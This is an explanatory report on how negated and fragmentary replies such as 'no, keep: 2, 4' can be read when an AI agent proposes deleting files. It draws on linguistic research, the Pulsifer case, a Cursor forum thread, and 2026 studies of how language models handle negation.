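The 50% may be too low, because selecting 13 cards takes some care. Only 76% of participants managed it when the condition was "does not have all three of". But many people also saw both readings as reasonable. When participants rated how reasonable each pattern of answers was on a seven-point scale, 44% of those who had read the "and" sentence gave both patterns at least the middle score, compared with 7% for the "or" sentence.

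Whether such a split makes a law ambiguous depends on how much doubt a judge will tolerate. Tobia and colleagues cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's observation that some judges call a text clear at 65 to 35, and others only at 90 to 10. By either standard, the "and" sentence isn't clear on its own.

The researchers also searched the United States Code, the collection of federal laws, and found 125 provisions laid out like the one in *Pulsifer*. They found wording that settled the reading in only two. One limits payments "in the aggregate", so "and" joins the amounts. The other limits how much of a debtor's income can go to creditors, with one limit for people who support a spouse or dependent and another for people who don't. Nobody can be in both groups, so the negation has to apply to each limit separately. In the other 123 provisions, readers have to rely on what they know about the subject,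 as the majority did.

News writing shows a clearer pattern. In a collection of more than a billion words from American news articles, "not drink and drive" appeared 299 times and "not drink or drive" once, while "not drink or smoke" appeared 107 times and "not drink and smoke" twice. Writers evidently prefer "or" when they want to rule out each of two things. The "drink and drive" count is weaker evidence because it is mostly one slogan repeated.

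To avoid relying on hand-picked phrases, Wells and colleagues labelled several hundred examples from treebanks, which are collections of text with each sentence's grammar marked. The examples had the form "John didn't buy cake and cookies" or "John didn't buy cake or cookies". In their initial results, as in the experiments, "not … or" usually means neither, while the preferred reading of "not … and" is less clear.

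### Why "didn't find Max and Tom" means neither

Logic alone would give "not A and B" the not-both reading, which doesn't explain why 38% chose "none of the three." The usual explanation is that "A and B" can name a group, much as "the girls" does. A plain statement about a group is true if it holds for every member and false if it holds for none. If it holds for only some, people hesitate to call it either. Linguists call this all-or-nothing pattern *homogeneity*. Adding "not" swaps true and false, but people still hesitate over the middle case.

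| Cats that Kate found | "Kate found Max and Tom" | "Kate didn't find Max and Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| both | true | false |
| one | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| none | false | true |

The negative sentence is clearly true only in the bottom row, which is the neither reading.

Ren's *An experimental investigation of the homogeneity of conjunctions* found the same pattern with longer lists in two experiments with 42 English speakers each. Participants saw which of four hidden toy cats a child had found, then judged a sentence such as "Nina didn't find Max, Coco, Luna and Tom" as completely true, completely false or neither. They called it true when Nina had found no cats and false when she had found all four. When she had found two, most chose "neither" and very few chose "true". Positive sentences that listed the cats showed the same gap between true and false. "Nina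 found all the cats" did not, because participants called it false when two were missing.

These results seem to conflict with the card experiment, where half the participants chose the not-both reading. One likely reason is that the lists contained different kinds of items. Ren's sentences named particular cats, while the cards had "a cat, dog, and elephant", meaning any cat, any dog and any elephant. Homogeneity is a property of expressions that refer to a definite group, so names should show it most clearly. Stressing "and" also favors the not-both reading, and Ren designed the sentences so that readers wouldn't stress it. Several examples in the *Pulsifer* opinions fit the explanation based on kinds of items. "I didn't like his mother and father" is about two particular people, and most listeners would take it to mean neither. A contract-drafting manual that the majority cites gives "Acme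 shall not notify Able and Baker" the same reading. The items in the safety valve are descriptions such as "a prior 3-point offense", which are more like the animals on the cards.

### Other languages divide the work differently

Szabolcsi and Haddican group Russian, Serbian, Italian and Japanese with Hungarian, where "not A and B" can only mean "neither A nor B". They group German with English, where stressing "and" brings out the "not both" reading. They trace the difference partly to this stress, since Hungarian speakers can stress their word for "and" only when correcting what someone has just said.

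The meaning of "or" in a negated sentence also varies by language. In English, "Mary didn't take hockey or algebra" normally means that she took neither, while a word-for-word Hungarian translation means that she missed one or the other.

| Languages | "not A and B" | "not A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| English, German | neither, or not both | neither |
| Hungarian, Russian, Serbian, Italian, Japanese | neither | not A, or not B |
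| Modern Hebrew, Bulgarian | neither comes naturally | neither |

A translation that keeps the original "and" or "or" can therefore change an instruction. If a Hungarian user writes the equivalent of "don't delete 2 and 4", a literal English translation adds an ambiguity. If the user writes the equivalent of "don't delete 2 or 4", the literal translation is stricter than the original. Users who type in a second language may translate this way themselves, although judgments about people's native languages can't show how often.

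The differences may also be smaller than the table suggests. Szabolcsi and Haddican relied mainly on the judgments of speakers they consulted and studied English and Hungarian in much more detail than the other languages. A later comparison of English, Hungarian, Spanish and Mandarin by Jasbi, Bermudez and colleagues, *Crosslinguistic Consistency in the Interpretation of Logical Connectives*, finds more agreement than earlier work had suggested.

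### "Don't delete 2 and 4"

In response to a numbered batch, this reply is a list of exceptions, which already favors the neither reading. The numbers also work like names, since each refers to one file. The agent's proposal to delete files 2 and 4 favors this reading too, because it creates the expectation that both will be deleted. Szabolcsi and Haddican observed that the neither reading sounds most natural when people expected both things to happen. An adviser can say "You haven't taken hockey and algebra" to a student who has to take both, but it sounds odd to a student who is free to take any course. They found the same construction in complaints, such as a customer's remark that a product doesn't work on Mac and Linux.

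Kagan's question about the contents of the list can still change the answer. Suppose files 2 and 4 are identical copies of the same photograph. Deleting one does no harm, but deleting both loses the picture, so "don't delete 2 and 4" could work like "don't drink and drive" and rule out only doing both.

Even then, the agent doesn't have to choose between the readings, because keeping both files complies with either one. The worst result is a spare copy on the disk. The justices had no such option, because Pulsifer either met the condition or didn't.

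The agent can avoid the problem in its own messages. "I won't delete 2 or 4" is clearer in English than "I won't delete 2 and 4". For users who may carry over the grammar of another language, "I'll keep 2 and I'll keep 4" is even safer because it contains no negation.

### "Delete 1, 3, not 5, 6"

In this reply it's unclear whether "not" reaches file 6 at all.

| What "not" covers | Files to delete | Files to keep |
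|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 1, 3, 6 | 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 1, 3 | 5, 6 |

The user doesn't mention files 2 and 4, so it's unclear what to do with them on either reading. The agent also can't tell what to do with file 6, even though the user did mention it.

The majority's point that an opening word can apply to several items doesn't settle what happens to 6, because there are two such words here. "Delete" applies to 1 and 3, and "not" applies to 5, but either could also apply to 6. In *Pulsifer*, by contrast, everyone agreed that the negation covered all three items and disagreed only about whether it covered them separately or together.

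Kagan compared Pulsifer's reading to the sum 5 − (2 + 1), in which a student adds before subtracting and gets 2. Without the parentheses, the minus sign applies only to the 2, and the result is 4. The comparison fits the user's reply even better, though typed English has no equivalent convention for how much a "no" covers.

The order of the numbers is only weak evidence that "not" covers both 5 and 6. A user who wanted file 6 deleted could have grouped the deletions and written "delete 1, 3, 6, not 5". But a user who went through the agent's list in order would put 6 last even if they wanted it deleted.

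A small change in wording or punctuation would help more. "Delete 1, 3; not 5, 6" groups the last two numbers, and "delete 1 and 3, not 5 or 6" clearly spares both. "Delete 1, 3 and 6, but not 5" clearly spares only file 5.

Controlled languages remove this kind of ambiguity by rule. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, is a restricted form of English that a program can translate into formal logic. Its rules give every permitted sentence exactly one interpretation, even if ordinary English would allow several. An agent's developers could likewise decide that "not" covers only the number directly after it. Given "delete 1, 3, not 5, 6", the agent would then always delete file 6, even if a user who didn't know the rule meant to keep it. Such rules work best when the writer knows them, so they suit the agent's messages better than the user's replies.

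## What "keep" and a bare list say about the items left out

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. After the agent changes files, the user reviews them one at a time and can click "Keep File" or "Undo File". One user asked the agent to rearrange some folders, then saw a file name in red and crossed out because the agent had deleted or moved the file. In a thread on Cursor's public forum, *When a file is deleted, what do "Keep File" and "Undo File" mean?*, the user asked whether "Keep File" would restore the file or confirm its removal.

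Clicking "Keep File" on a file the agent has deleted confirms the deletion. Another forum member explained that "Keep File" accepts the file's current state and clears it from the review, while "Undo File" restores the file as it was before the agent's changes. Anyone who clicks "Keep File" to rescue a deleted file therefore leaves it deleted and removes it from the list where they might have noticed the mistake. A further reply thanked the user for the complaint about the label and said the team had received it.

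"Keep" usually means "leave as it is now", so its effect depends on whether the agent asks before or after it acts. Cursor's agent makes its changes before the user reviews them, so if it has deleted a file, "keep" leaves the file deleted. If an agent asks before deleting anything, "keep" saves the file.

In the selection reading, "keep" applies to the proposed change and not to the file, as it does on Cursor's button. This sense is unusual for deletions, but people who click such a button all day may also use it when they type. One forum thread isn't enough to estimate how many users misunderstand the label, but the user who started it saw both meanings and couldn't tell from the screen which was right.

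### Where the missing words come from

"Keep: 2, 4" has a verb and two numbers but no noun to show what the numbers stand for. Linguists disagree about how people fill such gaps.

Jason Merchant proposed in 2004 that a fragment is a full sentence with most of its words left unpronounced. In Merchant's example, which *Fragments, ellipsis, and PF-repair* (2013) quotes, the answer "John" to "Who did she see?" comes from "She saw John". Kim, in *(Negated) fragment answers in English*, describes the procedure, in which the important phrase moves to the front of the sentence and the rest disappears. If an agent asks "Which files should I keep?", it works like this:

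1. The full answer is "You should keep files 2 and 4."
2. The important phrase moves to the front: "Files 2 and 4, you should keep."
3. The words that the question has already supplied disappear: "Files 2 and 4."

The form of short answers gives this account some support. The short answer to "Whose car did you take?" is "John's" and never "John", just as the full sentence needs "John's car". In German, where a preposition has to stay with its noun, the answer to "With whom has Anna spoken?" must include the word for "with". English lets speakers separate the two, and they can leave "with" out of the answer.

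On this account, omitted words must have a match in the antecedent. If the agent asks "Shall I delete these six files?" and the user answers "keep: 2, 4", the answer has a verb and lacks only a noun. The noun in the question is "files", so the answer means "keep files 2 and 4", and those files stay on the disk. If the agent had asked "Shall I make these six deletions?", the answer would mean "keep deletions 2 and 4", which is the selection reading.

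Kim doubts that people need such a close match. "Coffee" is a fine answer to "Why are you so nervous?", but it could be short for "I am so nervous because of coffee", "Coffee makes me nervous" or several other sentences. "Not me" is a fine answer to "Who's a fast reader?", although nobody would say "Not me is a fast reader". Passengers tell taxi drivers "To the airport, please" when nobody has asked them anything. If the situation can supply the missing words, a heading such as "Proposed deletions" might lead a user to think of deletions even when the agent's question mentions only files.

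Ginzburg and Fernández explain fragments without assuming a hidden sentence. They propose that people keep track of the question under discussion and combine the fragment with it. Dragone explains that the reader must first decide which of 15 types the fragment belongs to, because each type needs its own procedure. The types include plain rejections, helpful rejections and short answers. A short answer fills a gap in the question. For example, "Which files should I keep?" amounts to "I should keep x", and "2 and 4" replaces the x.

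"No, keep: 2, 4" doesn't fit neatly into any of these three types. The "no" can answer the agent's question on its own, and "keep: 2, 4" then looks like the answer to something else. That might be "Which files should I keep?", "Which deletions should I go ahead with?" or "Is there a problem with any of these?" The agent asked none of these, so the reader has to guess. (The antecedent isn't always the previous message, either. If the agent has shown two numbered lists, "2" may refer to the older one.)

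*The short answer* (Jacobson 2016), as Kim reports it, gives evidence against treating a short answer as a full sentence with some words unpronounced. Asked "Which math professor left the party at midnight?", someone can reply "Jill left the party at midnight, but I don't think she's a math professor". The reply "Jill, but I don't think she's a math professor" sounds odd. If "Jill" were the full sentence with some words unpronounced, both replies should sound equally good. Answering just "Jill" seems to accept the question's description of her, and this can mislead agents. A user who answers "2 and 4" to "Which of these unused files should I keep?" may seem to confirm that the files are unused, when they only wanted to save typing.

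### When a list counts as complete

If Ann asks who passed an examination and Bob answers "John and Mary", Ann will usually conclude that nobody else passed. This is *exhaustive interpretation*: she takes the list to be complete, so whoever is not on it is excluded. Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed a rule for it in 1984, and Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, restate the rule in terms of possible situations. Let A be the set of situations in which the answer is true, and let P be the property that the question asks about, such as having passed. Then

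exh(A, P) = {w ∈ A : there is no v ∈ A with v < w}

where v < w means that the two situations differ only in who has P, and that everyone who has P in v also has it in w, but not the other way round. In plain words, the listener assumes that nobody has the property unless the answer requires it.

Suppose the agent asks "Which files should I keep?" and the user answers "2 and 4". The answer is true as long as the user wants both of those files. Files 1, 3, 5 and 6 could each go either way, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of files to keep. The smallest of these contains only 2 and 4, and all the others include it. The rule therefore picks that set, and the agent can delete the remainder. If the agent asks "Which files should I delete?", the same steps turn the same answer into "delete only 2 and 4". (The choice between these two questions can also change which files people pick.)

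"Shall I delete these?" has no such gap to fill. "2 and 4" alone barely counts as an answer, and "keep: 2, 4" mentions only two of the six files the agent asked about. Schulz and van Rooij apply their rule to yes-or-no questions when the answer includes a condition. If Ann asks "Will Mary win?" and Bob replies "Yes, if John doesn't realize that she is bluffing", Ann will tend to conclude that Mary loses if John does realize. By the same reasoning, an agent told "yes, if you've backed them up" should leave any file that has no backup. But "keep: 2, 4" isn't a condition, so the rule gives a result only once the reader has decided what question the list answers.

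Putting this choice together with the two senses of "keep" gives four possible results, before the "no" comes into it.

| What "keep" applies to | The list is complete | The list may be partial |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Keep 2 and 4, delete the other four (exception) | Keep 2 and 4, the other four undecided (open) |
| The proposed deletion | Delete 2 and 4, keep the other four (selection) | Delete 2 and 4, the other four undecided |

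The bottom right cell is a weaker form of the selection reading. It would fit a user who starts approving deletions one by one and plans to approve more later.

Even a direct answer to a "which" or "who" question isn't always complete. When Ann asks "Who has a light?" and Bob says "John", she doesn't conclude that nobody else has one, because she needs only one light. Similarly, when an agent asks "Is there anything here you still need?", the user may name two files because two are enough to show that the answer is yes.

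A complete list also covers only the things the questioner was asking about. In an example from Schulz and van Rooij, Mr. Smith asks an employee to say who was at a meeting. The answer "John and Mary" may mean that none of Mr. Smith's other employees were there, though people from other companies could have been. Similarly, if a folder holds forty files and the agent listed six of them, "keep 2 and 4" shouldn't affect the other 34. If the agent later turns the reply into a rule such as "delete everything except 2 and 4" and runs it on the whole folder, it will delete those 34 files too.

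### What people expect beforehand

If file 2 is a report and file 3 holds its data, a user who types "keep 2" may want to keep both and think this too obvious to mention. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022) studied this kind of case in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*. In their example, Mary and Peter usually go out together, and someone asks which of Peter, Mary, Fred and Sue attended a show. The answer "Mary did" suggests that Peter stayed at home, but a listener who knows the couple's habit has reason to think he went too.

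They used the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, a family of mathematical models in which a speaker weighs how informative a message is against the effort of producing it, and the listener infers from the message what the speaker probably meant. In a simple version, the probability that a speaker chooses a message is proportional to L × e⁻ᶜ, where L is the probability that a literal-minded listener would assign to the speaker's intended meaning after hearing the message, and c is the effort of producing it.

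For illustration, let the effort of typing be 0 for "keep 2" (the report), 1 for "keep 2 and 3" (the report and its data) and 2 for "keep 2 but not 3". Suppose the listener already knows that the user wants the report and thinks there is a 90% chance that the user also wants the data. If the user wants only the report, "keep 2" scores 0.1, because a literal-minded listener would still be 90% sure that the user wants the data too. "Keep 2 but not 3" scores e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so this user types "keep 2" 42% of the time. If the user wants both files, "keep 2" scores 0.9 and "keep 2 and 3" scores e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so this user types "keep 2" 71% of the time. The listener uses Bayes' rule to combine these percentages with the original 90%.

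| Chance beforehand that the user wants file 3 too | Types "keep 2" if they want only file 2 | Types "keep 2" if they want both | Chance that the user wants file 3 after typing "keep 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 42% | 71% | 94% |

In the top row, leaving out file 3 makes it less likely that the user wants the file, as exhaustive interpretation predicts, but in the bottom row it makes this more likely. Cremers and colleagues call the latter an anti-exhaustive reading and tested whether people produce or understand answers this way.

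They found no sign of it. They did find strong evidence of exhaustive readings, which prior beliefs could influence. Prior beliefs also affected which message people chose, as RSA models predict. The best-fitting models had a built-in mechanism for exhaustive readings, similar to a silent "only" in the sentence. If this carries over to files, an agent that asks "Which should I keep?" has good reason to treat the list as complete, but less reason when an unnamed file clearly belongs with a named one.

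### "Keep 2" and "not 2"

The rule of Groenendijk and Stokhof goes wrong when the answer is negative. If Bob answers "Not John" to "Who passed the examination?", the smallest set of people who could have passed is the empty set, so Ann should conclude that nobody passed, but she clearly wouldn't. Von Stechow and Zimmermann suggested in 1984 that listeners look for the largest set after a negative answer, which would mean that everyone except John passed. Schulz and van Rooij report that most of their informants found this reading exceptional. The informants usually took "Not John" to mean that Bob knew nothing more about who had passed.

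If a user answers "Which files should I delete?" with "not 2 or 4", these proposals lead to three of the readings of the original reply.

| How the listener treats "Not John" | Conclusion about the other people | The same treatment of "not 2 or 4" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible set (Groenendijk and Stokhof) | They all failed | Keep all six files | Refuse-all |
| Largest possible set (von Stechow and Zimmermann) | They all passed | Delete 1, 3, 5, 6 | Exception |
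| Nothing beyond the literal meaning (Schulz and van Rooij's informants) | None | 1, 3, 5, 6 undecided | Open |

Schulz and van Rooij explain the difference between positive and negative answers by splitting the listener's reasoning into two steps. The listener first assumes that Bob is telling them everything relevant he knows, so if he answers "Mary", they infer that he doesn't know that Peter passed. To conclude that Peter *didn't* pass, the listener must also assume that Bob is well informed. People normally assume this, because there is little point in asking someone who doesn't know. But Bob can cancel the assumption by adding "as far as I know", or by answering in an unusual form such as a negative one, since someone who knew who had passed would name them.

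An agent needs to know what the user has decided. The listener's first step shows only that the user hasn't decided to keep file 1, which leaves open whether to delete it. The further assumption, that users are well informed about their own wishes, turns this into a decision not to keep file 1, so the agent may delete it. That assumption can fail because people often have no wishes yet about a file they haven't opened. Someone who recognized only files 2 and 4 could type the same reply as someone who had checked all six.

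Spector, in *Scalar Implicatures*, explains this differently, by what else the speaker could have said. Listeners compare a positive answer with all other positive answers. A user who types "keep 2" could have typed "keep 2 and 3", so leaving out 3 suggests that they don't want it. Listeners compare a negative answer only with answers built from the same denials. They therefore don't compare "not 2" with "not 2 and not 3", and leaving out 3 suggests nothing about whether the user wants it. Spector admits that these rules about which answers listeners compare are stipulations, so they describe the difference between positive and negative answers better than they explain it.

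The rules also cover mixed answers. If someone asks which of Peter, Mary and Jack came, "Peter, but not Mary" implies nothing about Jack. Likewise, the reply "delete 1, 3, not 5, 6" should imply nothing about files 2 and 4. "Delete 1, 3" alone would suggest that the user wants to keep all the others, and adding "not 5, 6" weakens that suggestion for 2 and 4. The agent has no approval to delete 2 and 4 in either case, but it has more reason to ask after the mixed answer.

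For the mixed cases, Spector relies on an informal inquiry in which most people had the expected intuitions, and Schulz and van Rooij give no numbers for their informants. The evidence for treating negative answers differently is therefore weaker than the evidence for reading positive ones exhaustively. Kim's study of American English counts uses of "not" but doesn't test what listeners conclude from them. Kim collected 335 varied fragments of the form "not X" and another 426 in which a pronoun followed "not". Sometimes "not" denies the whole sentence, as when someone answers "Did he help search?" with "Not to my knowledge". In other cases it applies only to the next phrase, often to set up a contrast, as in "Not him. But her."

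| What "not" applies to | Varied fragments | "Not" with a pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 35% | 81% |
| Only the next phrase | 7% | 12% |
| Either | 59% | 8% |

Someone who answers "Does that sound crazy?" with "Not to me" may simply be denying it, or may be hinting that other people would find it crazy. A user who answers "Not 2" may likewise be hinting that the other files can be deleted, but judging by Kim's counts, such a contrast is seldom the only possible reading.

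"Keep 2" and "don't delete 2" lead to the same result for file 2, but the first is a positive answer about keeping and the second is a negative answer about deleting. After "Which should I keep?", the list is a positive answer and probably complete. After "Shall I delete these?", "keep: 2, 4" is worded as a positive answer but means "don't delete 2 or 4". The colon supports the positive reading because it makes "keep" look like a heading, and people usually expect a list under a heading to be complete.

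### Is the reply a correction?

"No, keep: 2, 4" also resembles a correction such as "Max doesn't eat spinach but chard". Wu (2026), in *Syntax of negation in corrective but sentences*, analyzes this use of "but", which requires a negative before it and none after it, unlike the "but" in "Max eats spinach but hates it". In Wu's analysis, the sentence about chard is short for "Max doesn't eat spinach but eats chard", with the repeated verb left out. The negation covers only the half before "but", and the half after it is a positive statement.

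Wu's evidence includes the sentence "John didn't look at the planet with a telescope, but the star with binoculars". The binoculars are what John used, not something the star had, so "the star with binoculars" isn't a single phrase and the sentence must contain a second, silent "look at". Wu argues that "Max eats not spinach but chard" can also leave out repeated words, though it doesn't have to. In a pronunciation experiment that fits this view, speakers made a stronger break after "spinach" in "Max misses not spinach but chard" than in "Max doesn't mix spinach and chard".

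The user's reply has no "but", and it rejects something in the agent's question. If the reply is a correction, it could still replace any of three things.

| What the reply corrects | The correction in full | Deletions the user has approved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Don't delete the six files, but keep 2 and 4 | none |
| Two entries in the plan | Don't delete 2 and 4, but keep them | 1, 3, 5, 6, if the rest of the plan stands |
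| The list of files to delete | Don't delete all six, but only 2 and 4 | 2, 4 |

The contrast is simplest if the user is correcting two entries, because only the verb changes. If the user is correcting the whole plan, both the verb and the files change. This is also grammatical, since Wu's examples include "Mary didn't play checkers today, but chess yesterday", where both the game and the day change. So we can't tell from grammar whether the user is rejecting the plan or fixing two lines of it.

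A correction commits the speaker to what replaces the mistake. Someone who says "Max doesn't eat spinach but chard" has said that Max eats chard, but not whether Max eats kale. Similarly, "No, 1, 3, 5, 6" would replace the agent's six deletions with four that the user has explicitly approved. With "No, keep: 2, 4", the user states nothing about the other four. Even if the user is correcting only two entries, approval for deleting the other four has to come from the agent's proposal and the user's silence about them.

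### Why else name the files?

There is a good argument for the exception reading. A user who was refusing everything had little reason to type the numbers, and one who hadn't decided about the others could have typed "wait" or "let me check". Instead, they picked two numbers from the agent's list and put them under "keep". If they had also wanted file 3, they could easily have added it. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to save two files and didn't mind losing the rest.

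Much of this argument works only against the refuse-all reading. Naming 2 and 4 shows that the user sees them differently from the others, but that is also true on the open reading, where the user has decided about those two and not yet about the other four. The argument favors the exception reading over the open one only if the user considered every file. Picking two numbers shows that the user looked at the list, but they may not know what is in files 1, 3, 5 and 6.

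The user may also have named the files to explain the refusal. "No, keep: 2, 4" can mean "No, you were about to delete the contracts". Two mistakes in a list of six are a good reason to distrust the rest, so the user may be less willing to approve the other four deletions than before they noticed the mistakes.

The exception reading also makes the "no" hard to explain. A user who was happy with two thirds of the plan would have had good reason to type "yes, except 2 and 4", which is just as easy. This counts against the exception reading but doesn't rule it out, because people do say "no" when they only want to correct a detail.

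A longer list strengthens both the case for treating the unlisted items as approved and the case against it. If the agent proposes to delete 60 files, naming the two to keep is much easier than typing the numbers of the other 58, so a short list is a natural way to approve deleting the rest. But the user is also much less likely to have checked all 58.

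## How language models handle negation in tests

An agent that receives "no, keep: 2, 4" has to notice the negation, work out what it covers, and leave the right files alone. At least nine papers from 2026 test language models on some part of this task. None has a model propose a batch of actions and then interpret a user's "no", so they show where an agent might go wrong but not how often it would.

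The results depend on the kind of model. Anyone can download an *open model* and look inside it, so the evidence on how models process negation internally comes from open models, most of them small. *Frontier models*, the strongest of the closed models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to, usually do better, though not on every test.

Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were insensitive to "not", according to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Larger models did no better, and sometimes worse, unless their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

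### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models the same questions with and without a negation. For example, they followed "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city other than Madrid is a good answer. They built 105,048 such pairs from six existing collections of questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures, and kept half of them for the final test. They counted only cases where a model had answered the plain question correctly.

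| Model | Type | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | open | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | open | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | open | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 37% |

The closed models had no clear lead here, and the largest open model did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5. The Llama and OLMo figures leave out the picture questions because those two models accept only text. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always the right kind, such as another city.

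Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although greater confidence that Madrid is the capital, for example, should make that answer easier to avoid. They also tended to give particular answers to negated questions. Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer in 47% of cases when its usual answer to negated questions was different, and in 66% when the two were the same.

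These percentages probably overstate the problem for an agent. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might assume it was a typo and answer "Madrid". The researchers checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but they deliberately kept unnatural ones. The link with confidence fits this explanation, since a reader who is sure of the capital has more reason to suspect a mistake. "Don't delete 2" is a normal instruction, so nobody should expect a model to get it wrong 40 or 50% of the time.

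### How "Madrid" survives the "not"

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier words, and *neurons* help to raise or lower the scores of possible next words. By altering one part of the calculation at a time and checking how the answer changed, the researchers traced the effect of "not":

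1. In the early layers, the effect of "not" reaches the words that set the category, "the capital of". In the middle layers, it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
2. There it shifts the calculation in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Removing this shift brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases.
3. The attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" take less information from "Spain", so the score for "Madrid" falls.
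4. Other attention heads bring in more information about the category, so the answer is still a city.
5. Certain neurons raise the score of a favourite candidate in that category, such as "Paris".

This process does not reliably rule out the original answer. The model makes "Madrid" less likely and "Paris" more likely, but it can still answer "Madrid" if that answer was likely enough to begin with. The correction occurred even when the model repeated its answer, but it was too weak to change the result. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself.

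The researchers used this finding to design a training method. Let s₀ be the scores that the model gives to possible answers after the plain question, and s₁ the scores after the negated one. The training target is

s₀ + β(s₁ − s₀), with β ≥ 1

so a β above 1 exaggerates whatever change the "not" already makes. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 points after the plain question and by 2 after the negated one. The "not" has cut the lead by 4, which isn't enough. With β = 2 it cuts the lead by 8, and "Paris" wins by 2. The method demands a bigger win when the original lead was bigger. After this training, Gemma 3 12B repeated itself in 3% of cases instead of 42% on the kind of question it had trained on, and in 15% instead of 53% on the other five kinds.

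*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation of why models fail. The researchers gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores each model assigned to one right and one wrong answer. The models scored the right answer higher in 92 to 97% of the sentences without a negation but in only 45 to 58% of those with one, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95 to 98% of cases.

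In their account, the middle layers process the negation correctly, but attention heads in later layers override the result with words that often occur near the negated one. Switching off late attention heads raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64 and 69%. In the two models they studied most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they found some suppression of the negated concept, but the models relied more on building a new representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" leads to "solid" or "liquid".

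The two papers disagree about whether the mechanism for negation is too weak or is overridden by something else. Both may be right, because the tasks differ. "Not gas" has a few obvious alternatives that a model can learn as a unit, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. Switching off the late heads still left about a third of Zhou and colleagues' negated sentences wrong, so shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Neither team traced the mechanism in a closed model. Zhou and colleagues also compared scores for only a single next word, so the models could not reason before answering.

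The pull of an expected answer also shows up when the negation is an instruction. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told one open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to complete a phrase or answer a question in one word without using a certain word. The forbidden word was always the natural answer. Across 40,000 samples, the chance that the model used it anyway roughly followed

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

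where P is the probability of the word without the instruction. The formula gives about 5% when P is close to 0, 17% when P is 0.5 and 45% when P is close to 1. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had made the forbidden word *more* likely, compared with 13% of the successes.

Many of Rana's prompts ruled out every correct answer. For example, a model that must name the capital of France in exactly one word, without writing "Paris", has to either break the rule or answer incorrectly. An agent told not to delete a file can comply by leaving it alone. But if the agent has just proposed deleting file 2, that proposal may make the deletion more likely, much as the question about France makes "Paris" more likely. It would be worth testing whether agents that have proposed a deletion are more likely to carry it out after being told not to.

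### Marking where "not" stops

When a user replies "delete 1, 3, not 5, 6", the agent must decide how far the "not" reaches, which is called its scope. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests this skill in two small open models, GPT-J 6B and Qwen3 4B. The test sentences came from online reviews, and people had marked the scope of the negation in each. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, the scope runs to the end of the sentence. Each model saw ten solved examples and no instructions, and had to give the negation's scope in a new sentence, using one of four formats.

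| Format of the answer | GPT-J 6B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out the words in the scope | 57% | 76% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 23% | 70% |
| Give only the last word of the scope | 25% | 33% |
| Write 1 for each piece of text inside the scope and 0 for each piece outside it | 0% | 0% |

Only Qwen3 clearly beat a simple baseline, which scored 56 or 57%, and it did so in only two formats. A model that can identify where a scope ends should be able to give the scope's last word, but Qwen3 gave the correct last word less than half as often as it copied out the whole scope correctly. The zeros in the last format are less informative, because that format also requires the model to split the sentence into exactly the right pieces.

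GPT-J dates from 2021, and the researchers tested no frontier model. Each test sentence had a single speaker, and the scope always followed the "not". In "no, keep: 2, 4", most of what the "no" might cover is in the agent's earlier message, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can identify what the "no" covers.

### When someone says what "not" means

The best results for frontier models come from a test that removes the ambiguity. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules containing "not" and told them which of four established senses to use. The senses differ only when the rules depend on each other in a circle. Suppose that file A is needed if file B is not, and file B is needed if file A is not. Either file could be the only one needed, so whether file A counts as needed can depend on the sense of "not" being used.

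| Sense of "not" | How it works | Is file A needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept what is true in at least one consistent outcome | yes |
| Skeptical | Accept only what is true in every consistent outcome | no |
| Well-founded | Leave open anything that depends on such a circle | undetermined |
| Negation as failure | Treat something as false if an attempt to prove it fails | the attempt never ends |

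The main test used 120 sets of rules, and logic-solving programs supplied the correct answers. The table shows each model's accuracy after the researchers specified which sense of negation applied.

| Model | Type | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | frontier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | frontier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
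| o4-mini | frontier | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | open | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | open | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
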